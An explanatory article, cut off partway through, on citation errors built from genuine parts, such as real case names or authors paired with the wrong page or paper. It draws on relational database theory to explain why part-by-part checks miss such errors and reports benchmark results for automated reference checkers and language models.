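# Errors assembled from valid parts, and why surface checks miss them

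## What is an error assembled from valid parts?

A reference, a sentence or a piece of computer code can be wrong even though all its parts are genuine. An example is the legal citation "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) use it in *Who Checks the Citations?* to illustrate an error they counted in the output of ChatGPT models. They gave eight generations of the models the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. American lawyers identify a ruling by its name and where it is printed. "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 in volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, Second Series, which collects the rulings of federal appeals courts. The parenthesis gives the court and the year.

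Volume 995 does have a page 348. Disputes over grand jury subpoenas are common, and many real rulings go by that name. The Second Circuit did issue the ruling on that page, in 1993. But the ruling is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, an asbestos case. In a later New York court decision, a judge cites *Malcolm* for the factors that decide whether several asbestos claims should be tried together, such as whether the plaintiffs shared a worksite or an occupation.

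The citation is a composite error, meaning a false output in which every part passes when checked alone. A part is any piece of an output that one can check alone, such as a case name, a page number, an author, a module name in a program or a single statement in an essay. A link is a relation that must hold between parts for the whole to be true. In the Grand Jury citation, the link between the name and the page is broken. A local check tests one part alone, while a joint check tests whether the parts belong together. A clerk makes a local check by confirming that volume 995 has a page 348, and a joint check by opening the volume to that page and reading the name of the case. Local checks cannot test a link, however many the clerk makes, because each one covers only a single part.

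Whether an error counts as composite depends on which local checks are in use. The judge in another decision from the New York Courts cites *Malcolm* as beginning on page 346, so page 348 falls inside the ruling. A lookup that accepts any page of the volume will pass "995 F.2d 348". A stricter lookup that accepts only the first page of a ruling would reject it without checking the name, and the citation would then be an ordinary error in one part.

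ChatGPT runs on language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce words likely to follow the words before them. A hallucination is output from such a model that reads fluently but is false or has no basis in any real source. Composite errors are older than language models. For example, a lawyer who miscopies one digit of a citation can easily cite a real page of the wrong case. Composite errors matter now partly because of scalable oversight, the methods people or weaker AI systems use to judge work they could not do or fully check themselves. An obvious method is to break the work into pieces small enough to check, but a composite error can pass every check.

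### Inventions and simple mistakes

Many false references are easier to expose. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code for a publication, and entering a real one at the DOI website leads to that publication's page. An invented DOI usually leads nowhere, so a single lookup can reveal the problem. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) examined 100 false references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. One is an outright invention that credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article the named journal never published and gives an invented DOI. A reader can also spot a simple mistake, such as "Smtih" for "Smith", without checking the rest of the reference, but can still tell which work the author meant.

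Some real cases are harder to classify. Another reference in Ansari's set pairs an invented title on video annotation with a working link to a real preprint by other people. A reviewer who clicks the link sees a real paper and may stop checking. Searching for the title would expose the reference, so it is an invention with one valid part, and whether a reviewer catches it depends on which part they check.

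Strictly composite errors seem to be a minority among the false references that people have caught. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 as total fabrications and 27 as blends of real and false details. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) sorted 72 documented cases by type in *HALLMARK*, a test collection for reference checkers. Forty were realistic but wholly invented, and ten had dead DOIs. Only seven were clearly composite: four real papers with the wrong conference or journal, and three real titles with the wrong authors.

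Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found a different mix in computing education research. Of 30 false references, 13 were wholly invented and 17 attached false details to a real title. Part of the difference arises because Denny and colleagues deliberately looked at references with a real paper's title but the wrong authors. Some of the 17 may not be strictly composite, because the false author names may not belong to real people. All these counts cover only errors that somebody noticed. If composite errors are harder to notice, their true share is higher than the counts show.

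### Four kinds of check

One of the references that Denny and colleagues found credits David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox with "Programming Is Hard – or at Least It Used to Be", a 2023 conference paper, and includes a DOI. The table applies four checks to this reference, ordered from least to most effort.

| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Format check (local) | Whether a part is well formed | Pass. The DOI has the right shape and the year is a plausible year. |
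| Existence check (local) | Whether a register or database contains the part | Pass. The title, the conference and the DOI are real, and all three people are prominent scholars in the field. |
| Consistency check (joint) | Whether all parts match one and the same record | Fail. The three did not write this paper. |
| Support check (joint) | Whether the source says what the author cites it for | Depends on the sentence that cites it. It could pass. |

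Surface checks consist of format checks and existence checks. A format check takes very little computation, because a program can compare a string with a pattern without consulting an outside source. An existence check needs a query for each part. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a reference checker designed around the work these checks require. It looks first in a store of references it has already verified, then follows any link in the reference, then queries scholarly databases, and finally searches the open web. It stops as soon as the evidence is good enough to accept the reference as real.

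A consistency check, which compares a reference's fields with a record, is harder than it looks because valid references often differ from the record. Authors abbreviate first names, preprints change when a journal publishes them, and sometimes the record itself is wrong. Denny and colleagues examined by hand 828 references whose authors appeared not to match the publisher's database. In 229 of them, the printed reference was correct and the error was in the database's copy. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 225 had real errors in the author field. A program that treated every mismatch as an error would have wrongly flagged at least 417 of these references.

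The support check takes the most work because a person or program has to obtain and read the source. Kim and colleagues leave this check out of *HALLMARK* for that reason.

A reference can pass a check that takes a lot of work and still fail an easier one. A reader who follows the DOI in the Weintrop reference and finds the point the author wanted will be satisfied, and the wrong names will stay in print. The opposite can happen with the Grand Jury citation. If a lawyer notices the mismatch and corrects the name to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, with the proper first page, the citation becomes consistent. But if the brief still relies on it for a point about grand juries, only a support check will find the problem. A checker that skips either joint check will therefore miss some composite errors.

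### Measuring a verifier

A verifier is a program or model that accepts an output or flags it as false. Four numbers describe how well it works and what its flags are worth:

- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of false items that the verifier flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it wrongly flags.
- Prevalence is the share of all items that are false.
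- Precision is the share of flagged items that are false.

The first two belong to the verifier, at least on a given kind of material. Prevalence belongs to the material. Precision depends on all three, and it is usually what an editor or a judge wants to know, because it is the chance that a flag points to a real error. The formula follows from counting flags. Among all items, a share equal to prevalence × detection rate is false and flagged, and a share equal to (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate is correct and flagged anyway. So:

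precision = (prevalence × detection rate) / (prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

Figures from Kim and colleagues show how much a detector's precision depends on the share of references that are false. On their main test set, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, had a detection rate of 0.476 and a false positive rate of 0.050. They take 2% as a realistic share of false references at a conference. At that share, 10,000 references would include 200 false ones, and the model would flag about 95 of those along with 490 of the 9,800 correct ones. Its precision would be 16.3%, meaning that roughly one flag in six would be a real error. On the test set, where 54% of the references are false, its precision is about 92%. Precision measured on a test set with many errors is therefore of very little use to an editor judging ordinary submissions.

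For a fixed prevalence, precision depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate. Halving the false positive rate raises precision as much as doubling the detection rate. Since the detection rate cannot exceed 1, a verifier that already catches most errors can improve its precision much further only by raising fewer false alarms.

The detection rate can also mislead because it is an average over whatever errors the test contains. If a set of false references has nine outright inventions for every composite error, a verifier that runs only existence checks, and runs them perfectly, will have a detection rate of 90% but miss every composite error. Separate detection rates for each type of error are therefore more informative than a single overall rate.

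### A disputed boundary

Researchers and conference organizers disagree about which of these errors count as "hallucinations". The usual test case is a real paper cited with the wrong venue. Li and colleagues classify such a citation as hallucinated, and treat only differences of format, such as an abbreviated venue name, as harmless. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is about as strict. It labels a reference fake if the title, authors, identifier, venue or year conflicts with the evidence, but allows for changes between a preprint and its published version.

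Conference rules vary more. Kim and colleagues report that the International Conference on Machine Learning told its area chairs in 2026 to count a reference as hallucinated only if nobody can find a document with a similar title. A wrong venue or a swapped author list does not meet that test. The Weintrop reference would therefore not be a hallucination under this rule, although Denny and colleagues count it as one under a definition they describe as deliberately conservative. The International Conference on Learning Representations grouped references to missing documents with those containing "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information".

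The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after human experts confirmed that the papers cited nonexistent works. ACL (2026) calls a citation "a formal assertion of a relationship between works" and treats a fabricated one as a breach of ethics. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at conferences in the same field. They argue against automatic penalties because such errors can be unintentional, and prefer checks before submission and voluntary corrections. Spinellis, in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, quotes a colleague who goes further, saying that hallucinated references "are very much typos" and leave a paper's conclusions intact. Ansari rejects the comparison because a fabricated reference, unlike one with a typo, doesn't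 lead the reader to any source.

Ansari's argument is convincing for works that do not exist but much weaker for a real paper with the wrong venue, which a reader can find quickly. Wrong authors are a harder case because the reader can still find the paper, but the people who wrote it lose the credit. Kim and colleagues suggest that the answer should depend on the job. A program chair screening for fabrication can ignore a wrong venue, but a copy editor cannot. The choice also affects which verifier looks best. When they rescored 20 verifier configurations, counting flags on real but misdescribed papers as false accusations, 16 changed rank and a different one came first.

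A citation that pairs a real paper with a real venue where it did not appear is a composite error, whether a model or a tired author wrote it. The term does not indicate who is to blame or how serious the error is.

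## Why do checks on the parts miss a false whole?

Local checks miss composite errors because they accept any mixture of genuine parts, and false mixtures can far outnumber true ones. A small example makes it possible to count them. Suppose that only three papers on owls exist, and that each has its own author, title and venue:

| Author | Title | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | "Owl Hearing" | *Birds* |
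| Baker | "Owl Flight" | *Forests* |
| Clark | "Owl Diets" | *Night Animals* |

An existence check on the author accepts any of the three names in the first column, and similar checks accept any of the three titles and three venues. A reference passes if it takes one value from each column, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 references pass. Only the three in the table's rows are true. The other 24 are composite errors, such as one that credits Adams with "Owl Flight" in *Night Animals*.

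Now suppose each paper also has a DOI, and a fourth existence check confirms that the DOI is real. Then 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 references pass, but still only three are true. The fourth check catches invented DOIs, but it accepts a real DOI on the wrong paper, so the number of composite errors that pass rises from 24 to 78. Without a joint check, each extra detail may belong to a different paper, even though a longer reference can look more trustworthy because more of its details check out.

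If m papers share no values and each reference has n fields, mⁿ references pass and m of them are true. For 1,000 papers and three fields, a billion references pass and one in a million is true. A larger register therefore lets more composite errors through, although it also keeps the checks from rejecting real papers that a smaller register lacks. Fewer references pass if papers share values. If two of the owl papers had appeared in the same venue, 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 references would pass instead of 27.

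The count shows only that passing a check proves little by itself. These proportions are not error rates, because authors and language models do not choose fields at random, and most references in ordinary papers are true.

### Stricter checks on the parts

The same argument works for any output with a fixed set of fields. Let R be the set of true combinations, such as the three rows above. In database theory R is a relation, a term that Codd (1970) took from mathematics in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks*. A relation is a set of rows in which the values in each column come from a given set. The paper also defines a projection, which keeps some columns of a table and drops the others, along with any duplicate rows. Let P₁ be the projection of R onto its first column, which is the list of values in that column, and let P₂ to Pₙ be the lists for the other columns.

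An existence check against a complete register accepts a value if it is on the list for its column. Together, the n checks accept the product P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ, which contains every combination with one value from each list. All the true combinations are in the product, and the composite errors are whatever else it contains:

composite errors = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ) − R

No set of local checks can catch a composite error without also rejecting something true. Any local check amounts to a list of acceptable values for one column, so n local checks accept every combination of values from their n lists. If they never reject a true combination, each list must include every value that appears in its column in any true combination, and the checks will then accept every composite error too. In the owl example, a local check can stop the false Adams reference only by banning Adams, "Owl Flight" or *Night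 Animals*, and each ban would also reject a real paper.

The stricter page lookup for the *Malcolm* citation fits this pattern. It rejects page 348 because its list of acceptable pages is shorter, but it still accepts one ruling's name with another ruling's first page.

Local checks are enough when R equals the whole product, meaning that every combination of valid parts is valid. Fagin (1977), in *Multivalued Dependencies and a New Normal Form for Relational Databases*, treats this as a special case in a broader theory of independent columns. For example, if a set menu allows any starter with any main course, a waiter can check an order one dish at a time. References can't be checked one part at a time, because each author has written only a few of the titles. Formal proofs can be checked step by step, since a proof is valid whenever every step follows from earlier ones.

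### Splitting a table and joining it again

Database designers met the same problem when they split large tables into smaller ones to avoid storing the same fact many times. To put two small tables back together, a database can use a natural join, which combines each row of one table with every row of the other that agrees on the columns they share. The result can contain rows that the original table did not. A textbook chapter, *Multivalued Dependencies, Join Dependencies and Further Normal Forms*, gives an example that includes these three rows:

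| Flight | Day | Plane type |
|---|---|---|
| 106 | Monday | 747 |
| 106 | Thursday | 747 |
| 106 | Thursday | 1011 |

Suppose a designer splits a table of flights, days and plane types into two tables, one listing each flight's days and the other its plane types. Flight 106 has two days in the first table and two plane types in the second. Joining the tables on the flight number pairs each day with each plane type, which makes four rows. The new row falsely shows flight 106 using a 1011 on Monday.

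Database researchers call such a row a spurious tuple ("tuple" means row). The composite errors that pass existence checks are exactly these spurious tuples. Kenig and Weinberger (2022), in *Quantifying the Loss of Acyclic Join Dependencies*, measure the loss from a split as the number of spurious tuples divided by the number of original rows. For the three flight rows, the loss is 1/3. Splitting the owl table into single columns leaves no shared column to match on, so the join produces every combination of their values. The loss is then 24/3 = 8, or 78/3 = 26 with the DOI column.

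Someone who has only the small tables cannot identify the false row, however closely they study them. The textbook chapter gives a second version of the flight table, in which flight 106 really can use a 1011 on Monday, and that version splits into exactly the same small tables. The separate lists of owl authors, titles and venues provide even less information, because there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to match them up into three papers.

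Codd warned of a related mistake, the "connection trap", which is concluding that a supplier serves a project because the supplier provides a part the project uses. The project may get that part from another supplier.

A split is lossless if joining the small tables gives back exactly the original. Fagin proved that a split into two tables is lossless exactly when the original table passes the following test. Whenever two rows agree on the shared columns, swapping their values in the columns of one small table must produce rows that are already in the original. The flight table fails because swapping the plane types of its first and third rows produces a row with a 1011 on Monday, which is not in the table. It would pass if flight 106 could use either plane type on either day. Once the flight number is known, the day would then give no information about the plane type.

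A table can pass the test by luck. *Mining Approximate Acyclic Schemes from Relations* (2019) describes a table of four rows that splits losslessly into four smaller tables, but adding a fifth row makes the join produce a spurious row. To be sure a split will stay lossless as the data change, a designer needs a rule about the data, such as a functional dependency, which holds when the value in one column determines the value in another. For example, an airline might use only one plane type for each flight number.

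*Functional and Join Dependency*, another textbook chapter, proves that if a designer knows only functional dependencies, a split into two tables is certain to be lossless only when the shared columns determine all the other columns of at least one table. Zaïane explains in *Lossless-Join Decomposition* that each shared value then has a unique row in one of the tables, so the join cannot produce false combinations of values.

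### Checking the parts in pairs

A checker could also test pairs of fields instead of single fields. This works for the owl papers, because every value belongs to only one paper. It doesn't work in general, and three rows are enough for a counterexample:

R = {(a, b, c′), (a, b′, c), (a′, b, c)}

The combination (a, b, c) is not in R, but it passes every pair check because (a, b) occurs in the first row of R, (a, c) in the second and (b, c) in the third. Checks on single fields would accept all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, five of them false. Pair checks accept four, and the only false one is (a, b, c).

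*Functional and Join Dependency* gives an example. The Cinoche theater buys coffee, a distributor named Smart supplies coffee, and Cinoche is a customer of Smart. It doesn't follow that Cinoche buys coffee from Smart. It may buy coffee from another distributor, Leclerc, and only wine from Smart.

The same thing can happen with a short reference that gives only an author, a venue and a year. Suppose Evans presented a paper at a conference in 2019 and published a journal article in 2021, while Hall presented a paper at the same conference in 2021. A reference to a 2021 conference paper by Evans describes a paper that doesn't exist, but it passes a check on each pair of details, because Evans has a paper from that conference and a paper from 2021, and the conference took place in 2021.

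Checking details in pairs is enough if the right rule connects them. *A Simple Guide to Five Normal Forms in Relational Database Theory* (Kent, 1983) gives the example of an agent named Smith who sells Ford cars and GM trucks, but not Ford trucks or GM cars. Recording what Smith sells requires listing agent, company and product together. But if agents who sell a type of product always sell it for every company they represent that makes it, three tables of pairs (agent and company, company and product, agent and product) record everything. References have no comparable rule. Evans may have published in 2021 and spoken at a conference that met in 2021, but spoken there in a different year.

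A checker with no register can still compare statements with each other, but if it compares them only two at a time, it can also miss a contradiction. For example, a report might include the statements that Ann and Bob work in the same building, that Bob and Carla work in different buildings, and that Ann and Carla work in the same building. Any two of these statements are consistent, so the checker finds no error, even though all three can't be true together.

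*Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (2020) gives the database version, with three small tables. Any two of them agree on the column they share, but no single table could have produced all three. *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* (2025) explains that pairwise agreement guarantees a consistent whole only when the layout of the tables is "acyclic", which roughly means that the shared columns link the tables in a tree rather than a loop. The three office statements form a loop. Even in a tree, tables that agree pairwise can fit together and still be false.

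### When one lookup is enough

A much simpler joint check is available when one of the fields is a key, meaning that each value identifies a single row. Codd gives the example of a table of parts, in which the part number is a key but the color is not, because several parts can have the same color. For papers that have one, a DOI is a key, and a checker can use it as follows:

1. Look up the DOI and retrieve its record.
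2. Compare the author, title and venue in the reference with those in the record.
3. Accept the reference only if all three match.

If the register is complete and correct, this procedure accepts exactly the true references. A reference that matches the record is in R, because the record is a row of R. A true reference always matches, because R has only one row with that DOI. In the owl example, only three of the 81 combinations pass. The procedure also solves the problem with pairs, because the author, title and venue must all match the same row.

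The joint check can take fewer queries than the local checks it replaces. Four separate existence checks take four queries and miss 78 false references, while checking by key takes one query and three comparisons. A single DOI lookup shows that the Weintrop reference lists the wrong authors.

However, a mismatch doesn't show which part is wrong. The writer may have found the right paper and copied the wrong names, or meant a different paper and copied the wrong DOI.

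In Codd's table of shipments, the key has three columns, because only the supplier, part and project together identify a row. Each of the three is also a foreign key, so its value must appear as a key in another table, such as a list of suppliers. A database that enforces this rule checks separately that each value exists. Codd's sample has five shipments involving three suppliers, four parts and three projects. At least 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations satisfy the rule, and at least 31 of them match no shipment in the table. To find those, the database has to look up all three values together. American case citations are similar, since neither the volume nor the page identifies a ruling alone, but together they usually do.

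### What a lookup leaves open

A lookup compares a reference with the register, which is never a perfect copy of R. The checker may flag a correct reference if the register lacks its record, or accept an error if the register contains a false record. For example, once a scholarly index has recorded a false reference, checking the reference against that record will confirm it. In software, an attacker can create the missing entry by registering a package under a name that models tend to invent.

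Variant spellings also force a trade-off between false positives and missed errors. A strict comparison would treat "123 Main St., New York" and "123 Main Street, NYC" (an example from Kent) as different addresses, while a looser one might also match some addresses that are actually different.

Many references have no DOI, and an author's name is a poor substitute because people share names. In another of Kent's examples, one John Smith lives in New York and another in San Francisco. Searching a register for a shared name can return papers by several people, so the checker has to compare the reference with each paper and accept it only if a single record matches every field. A program that finds the author in one record and the venue in another will accept a composite error.

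The link between a source and a claim is even harder to check, because no ordinary register stores it. A DOI determines a paper's title and authors, but not the sentences that cite the paper. A paper can support many claims, several papers can support the same claim, and writers can phrase a claim in endless ways, so nobody can list all the true pairs in advance. This is why the *Malcolm* citation can still fail a support check even after every detail is corrected to match the record.

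## Which automated checkers catch false scientific references?

References to works that do not exist rose sharply in scientific papers after authors began using language models. The rise appears in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, and on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints, papers not yet published in a journal. A conservative estimate, from an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, is 146,932 such references in 2025 alone. The problem is worst in fields that adopted AI quickly and among small and early-career teams, and the false references tend to credit scholars who are already prominent. Preprint moderators and journals catch only a fraction of them. The total number of faulty references must be higher, because this count leaves out real papers cited with the wrong authors or venue.

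GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI-written text, ran its reference checker on 4,841 papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025. The checker flags any reference it can't confirm through web searches, scholarly databases or the reference's own links. GPTZero's staff reviewed each flag and confirmed 100 false references in 53 papers, most of which had only one or two. All 53 papers had already passed three to five expert reviewers.

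Besides the total fabrications and the blends, Ansari found four references with another paper's identifier, two with leftover template text such as "Firstname Lastname", and one with an invented title that suits its supposed author. One of the blends cites "MuSR", a real paper on reasoning in language models. The reference leaves out two of its authors, adds a well-known researcher as an author, and moves the paper from ICLR 2024 to EMNLP 2023. Each name, the title and the conference would pass an existence check, so this is a composite error.

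Ansari also reports that all 100 references combined at least two kinds of failure. This is less striking than it sounds, because the coding procedure gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category, and Ansari was the only coder. In 29 references, the secondary failure was an identifier or link that leads to a real but different paper. This was the primary failure in another four, so 33 of the 100 references could reassure a reviewer who clicked the link and looked no further.

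### How *HALLMARK* tests a checker

We can't calculate a detection rate from GPTZero's audit, because nobody knows how many false references its checker missed. To measure one, testers need references already labeled correct or false. *HALLMARK* has 2,526 of them, 1,036 correct and 1,490 false.

Kim and colleagues took nearly all the correct references from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, choosing papers from five large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. They kept a reference only if at least two databases contained its title. They made most of the false references by altering real ones according to fixed rules, such as replacing the author list with another paper's. They generated others with a language model and wrote some by hand to evade particular checks. Another 108 false references came from published papers.

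The false references fall into 14 types, in three tiers that reflect how much work a person would need to expose them:

- Easy errors take one lookup or none. Examples are a dead DOI and a publication year in the future.
- Medium errors require comparing fields. A real paper may have the wrong venue or another paper's authors, for instance.
- Hard errors include realistic inventions and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need".

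Each reference also comes with the expected results of six smaller tests, which check whether the DOI works, the title exists, the authors match the paper, the venue is real and correct, the entry has all its fields, and the databases agree. The altered "Attention" reference passes the tests on its DOI, authors, venue and fields. Only a checker that compares titles closely will detect the change.

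The next table gives results for the main test set of 1,119 references, of which 606 are false. The last column shows precision at 2% prevalence, calculated with the precision formula.

| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 0.218 | 0.043 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 11% |
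| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 0.967 | 0.478 | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 0.820 | 0.051 | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.037 | 35% |

The DOI lookup checks whether a reference's DOI exists, and it misses almost four in five false references. Without the simple format checks that run before it, it would catch only DOIs that don't resolve. It also can't test many entries, since fewer than half of the correct references in *HALLMARK* include a DOI.

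The language models in the table's next five rows judged one reference at a time, without search, using only what they had learned in training. A high detection rate often came from flagging a large number of references. In the earlier example of 10,000 references, DeepSeek-V3.2 would catch 182 of the 200 false ones but raise about 6,900 false alarms, compared with 490 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek's stated confidence would not help an editor tell the correct flags from the false alarms, because its median was 0.95 for both right and wrong verdicts.

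Small models were useless for this job. Kim and colleagues tested four versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and each wrongly flagged at least 94% of the correct references. The larger versions did no better than the smallest. All the models in these tests are older than today's leading ones, which may well score higher.

### Swapped authors

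References with swapped authors are a good test of whether a checker catches composite errors, because both the title and the authors are real. A checker that can detect this error should flag these references much more often than correct ones.

| Checker | Correct references flagged | Swapped authors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | 45% |
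| Qwen3-VL-235B | 55% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 94% |
| bibtex-updater | 5% | 99% |

Swapping a reference's authors doesn't affect the DOI lookup, which checks a different field. More surprisingly, it also makes little difference to how often GPT-5.1, Qwen3-VL-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 flag a reference. They flag about half of these errors or more, but they flag correct references almost as often, so an editor can learn almost nothing from a flag about whether the authors are right. The test set has at most 76 references of any one type, which is too few to read much into gaps of a few points. The two Claude models clearly do better at telling the two apart. Without search, a model can recognize a swapped author list only if it learned who wrote the paper during training, and the Claude models' training may have covered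 these well-known conference papers better.

That advantage did not carry over to citations that ChatGPT had actually produced. Kim and colleagues ran several checkers on 341 such citations, which William Walters and Esther Wilder had checked by hand in 2023. The citations span 42 topics, and 169 of them are false. Of the false ones, 139 are complete inventions, and the better checkers caught nearly all of these. bibtex-updater caught every one, and GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 each caught 96%. Only 12 had swapped authors, but bibtex-updater and GPT-5.1 caught just three each, and Sonnet 4.6 caught two of the 11 on which it gave a verdict.

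Twelve citations is a small sample, but bibtex-updater's drop from 99% to 25% is too large to ignore. It missed 12 false citations in all, all with altered authors or an altered title. Each time, it found the real paper but didn't flag the altered details. *HALLMARK* replaces the entire author list with another paper's, which produces an obvious mismatch, but a language model may get only some of the names wrong.

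ChatGPT's errors also became harder to catch as the model behind it improved. Sonnet 4.6 detected 94% of the false citations from GPT-3.5 but 58% of those from GPT-4. bibtex-updater's detection rate fell from 99% to 84%. GPT-4 invented fewer works, and more of its errors were subtle changes to real ones. If the pattern holds, newer models will produce fewer false references, but a larger share will be composite errors.

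### Checking against a record

The program bibtex-updater is a consistency check in the sense used here. It searches several databases by title and first author and scores each record it finds, giving the title 70% of the weight and the authors 30%. It then compares the best match with the reference field by field. If it can't find enough evidence either way, it leaves the reference undecided, and the scores here count undecided references as accepted. Its results vary a great deal with the kind of error:

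| What is false | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Authors, title and venue come from different papers | 1.000 |
| The DOI is real, but the title and authors are invented | 1.000 |
| The authors belong to another paper | 0.985 |
| A preprint appears as a conference paper | 0.677 |
| A preprint has the wrong venue and year | 0.612 |
| A published paper has the wrong venue | 0.447 |
| Authors are missing from the middle of the list | 0.219 |

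The merged references in the top row are the purest composite errors, and the program catches all of them. A reference that combines a real DOI with an invented title and authors is not strictly composite, but it passes a DOI lookup.

bibtex-updater caught every reference with more than one defect and 75% of those with a single defect. A joint check of the fields needs only one clear mismatch to flag a reference, and a reference assembled from three papers gives it more chances to find one.

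The top score is also less useful than it looks, because Kim and colleagues could not trace any merged citation to a documented incident and included the type as a stress test. Wrong venues occur in practice, and the program misses more than half of them, partly because scholarly databases often don't distinguish papers that appeared at a conference from those available only as preprints. Missing authors are even harder to catch, because correct references often shorten the author list. A checker that flagged every incomplete list would catch more of these errors but also raise many more false alarms.

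Newer models with more time to reason did not clearly solve the problem. In a small trial with five references of each type, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught four of the five merged references with its largest reasoning budget. It caught none of the references with missing authors, whatever its budget.

### Why more searching can raise false alarms

Letting a language model search databases can help it catch more false references, but it can also make it flag more correct ones. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.1 up to five lookups per reference, its detection rate rose from 0.837 to 0.967, and its false positive rate rose from 0.411 to 0.478. The false positive rate rose more for Sonnet 4.6, which flagged 43% of the correct references with bibtex-updater available as a tool, compared with 13% without tools in a run from the same month.

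The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Every scholarly database lacks some real papers, so this approach wrongly flags more of them with each database a model consults. Suppose three databases each lack 20% of real papers, independently. A real paper then has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% chance of appearing in all three. A checker that flags any reference missing from at least one database would wrongly flag the other 49%. A checker that flags only references missing from all three would wrongly flag 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of real papers.

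To isolate this effect, Kim and colleagues removed the language model. They searched for every title in CrossRef, where publishers register DOIs, in OpenAlex, an open index of research, and in arXiv. They then applied three rules to the same search results:

| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 0.835 | 0.729 |
| Flag if fewer than half have it | 0.417 | 0.201 |
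| Flag only if all three lack it | 0.251 | 0.049 |

The strictest rule for flagging cuts false alarms by a factor of 15, but it also misses three quarters of the false references. This is because the searches only check whether a title exists, and when a real paper is cited with the wrong venue, its title may be in every database. The search also accepted close matches, so a title with one word changed could pass.

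Comparing the other fields with the record recovers most of the lost detections without the false alarms. This is how bibtex-updater reaches a detection rate of 0.820 with a false positive rate of 0.051. Adding databases helps such a checker because each one gives it another chance to find the paper's record. The checker also does not treat one missing record as proof of fabrication.

A checker can also mistake a failed search for a missing record. During the tests, the scholarly search engine Semantic Scholar refused requests that used the team's access key. A checker that makes this mistake will flag real papers whenever a database is unavailable.

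### A two-stage checker

The best result in *HALLMARK* came from running bibtex-updater first, then using a language model to check only the references that bibtex-updater left undecided. With Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, this method caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the correct ones. On a separate test set of 831 references, it again caught 99% of the false references and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the correct ones.

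Kim and colleagues caution that these figures are an upper bound, because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and several of the six smaller tests mirror steps in the program. However, an audit of the labels found 52 real papers that the team had wrongly marked as false, and bibtex-updater had accepted 40 of them. This is some evidence that the result is not purely circular, since a program simply tuned to the labels should have reproduced more of the mistakes.

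The second stage also contributed less than the headline figures suggest. On the main test set, bibtex-updater settled 882 references and passed 237 to Sonnet 4.6, which flagged 151, cleared two and left 84 undecided. The headline figures count undecided references as flagged, so flagging all 237 without the model would have changed the outcome for only two references and scored almost the same.

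That shortcut works on this test set because nearly all the unsettled references were false. Correct references had to appear in at least two databases to enter the set, so real papers that are hard to find were unlikely to be included. The submissions an editor receives aren't filtered this way. They may cite old books, technical reports and papers from small journals, and a rule that treats "can't find it" as "false" would flag many of these.

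The cascade performed worse on biomedical papers. Its first stage, bibtex-updater, left 71% of 152 correct references to papers from 2021 to 2023 undecided. The program was designed around the conventions of AI conferences and had difficulty matching biomedical records. The second stage, Sonnet 4.6, was useful here because it reached a verdict on all the correct references. But the cascade's false positive rate rose to 18.9%. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be just under 10%, compared with 35% on the main test set.

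Language models that work without search often flag correct references to recent papers as false. Eight of the 12 models that Kim and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 59% and 89% of correct references to papers from 2024 and 2025. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ran later than most, flagged 7% and 12%. But on biomedical papers from 2026, all 11 models tested, including these two, flagged about 95% or more of the correct references. In 89% of these false alarms, the model's explanation cited the date, for example by calling 2026 "the future". Telling the models their training cutoff reduced the false alarms, but mostly because they then declined to judge. This weakness matters a great deal at a conference, because new work often cites papers only a few months old.

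### A second benchmark, and conflicting results

*CiteAudit* uses larger test sets and includes more references from real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues built one set with 3,586 correct references and 2,500 false ones, which they made by altering real references. The alterations include changed titles, invented or missing authors, wrong venues and years, and mismatched DOIs. They collected a second set from papers and preprints, with 2,889 correct and 467 false references, and verified the labels by hand.

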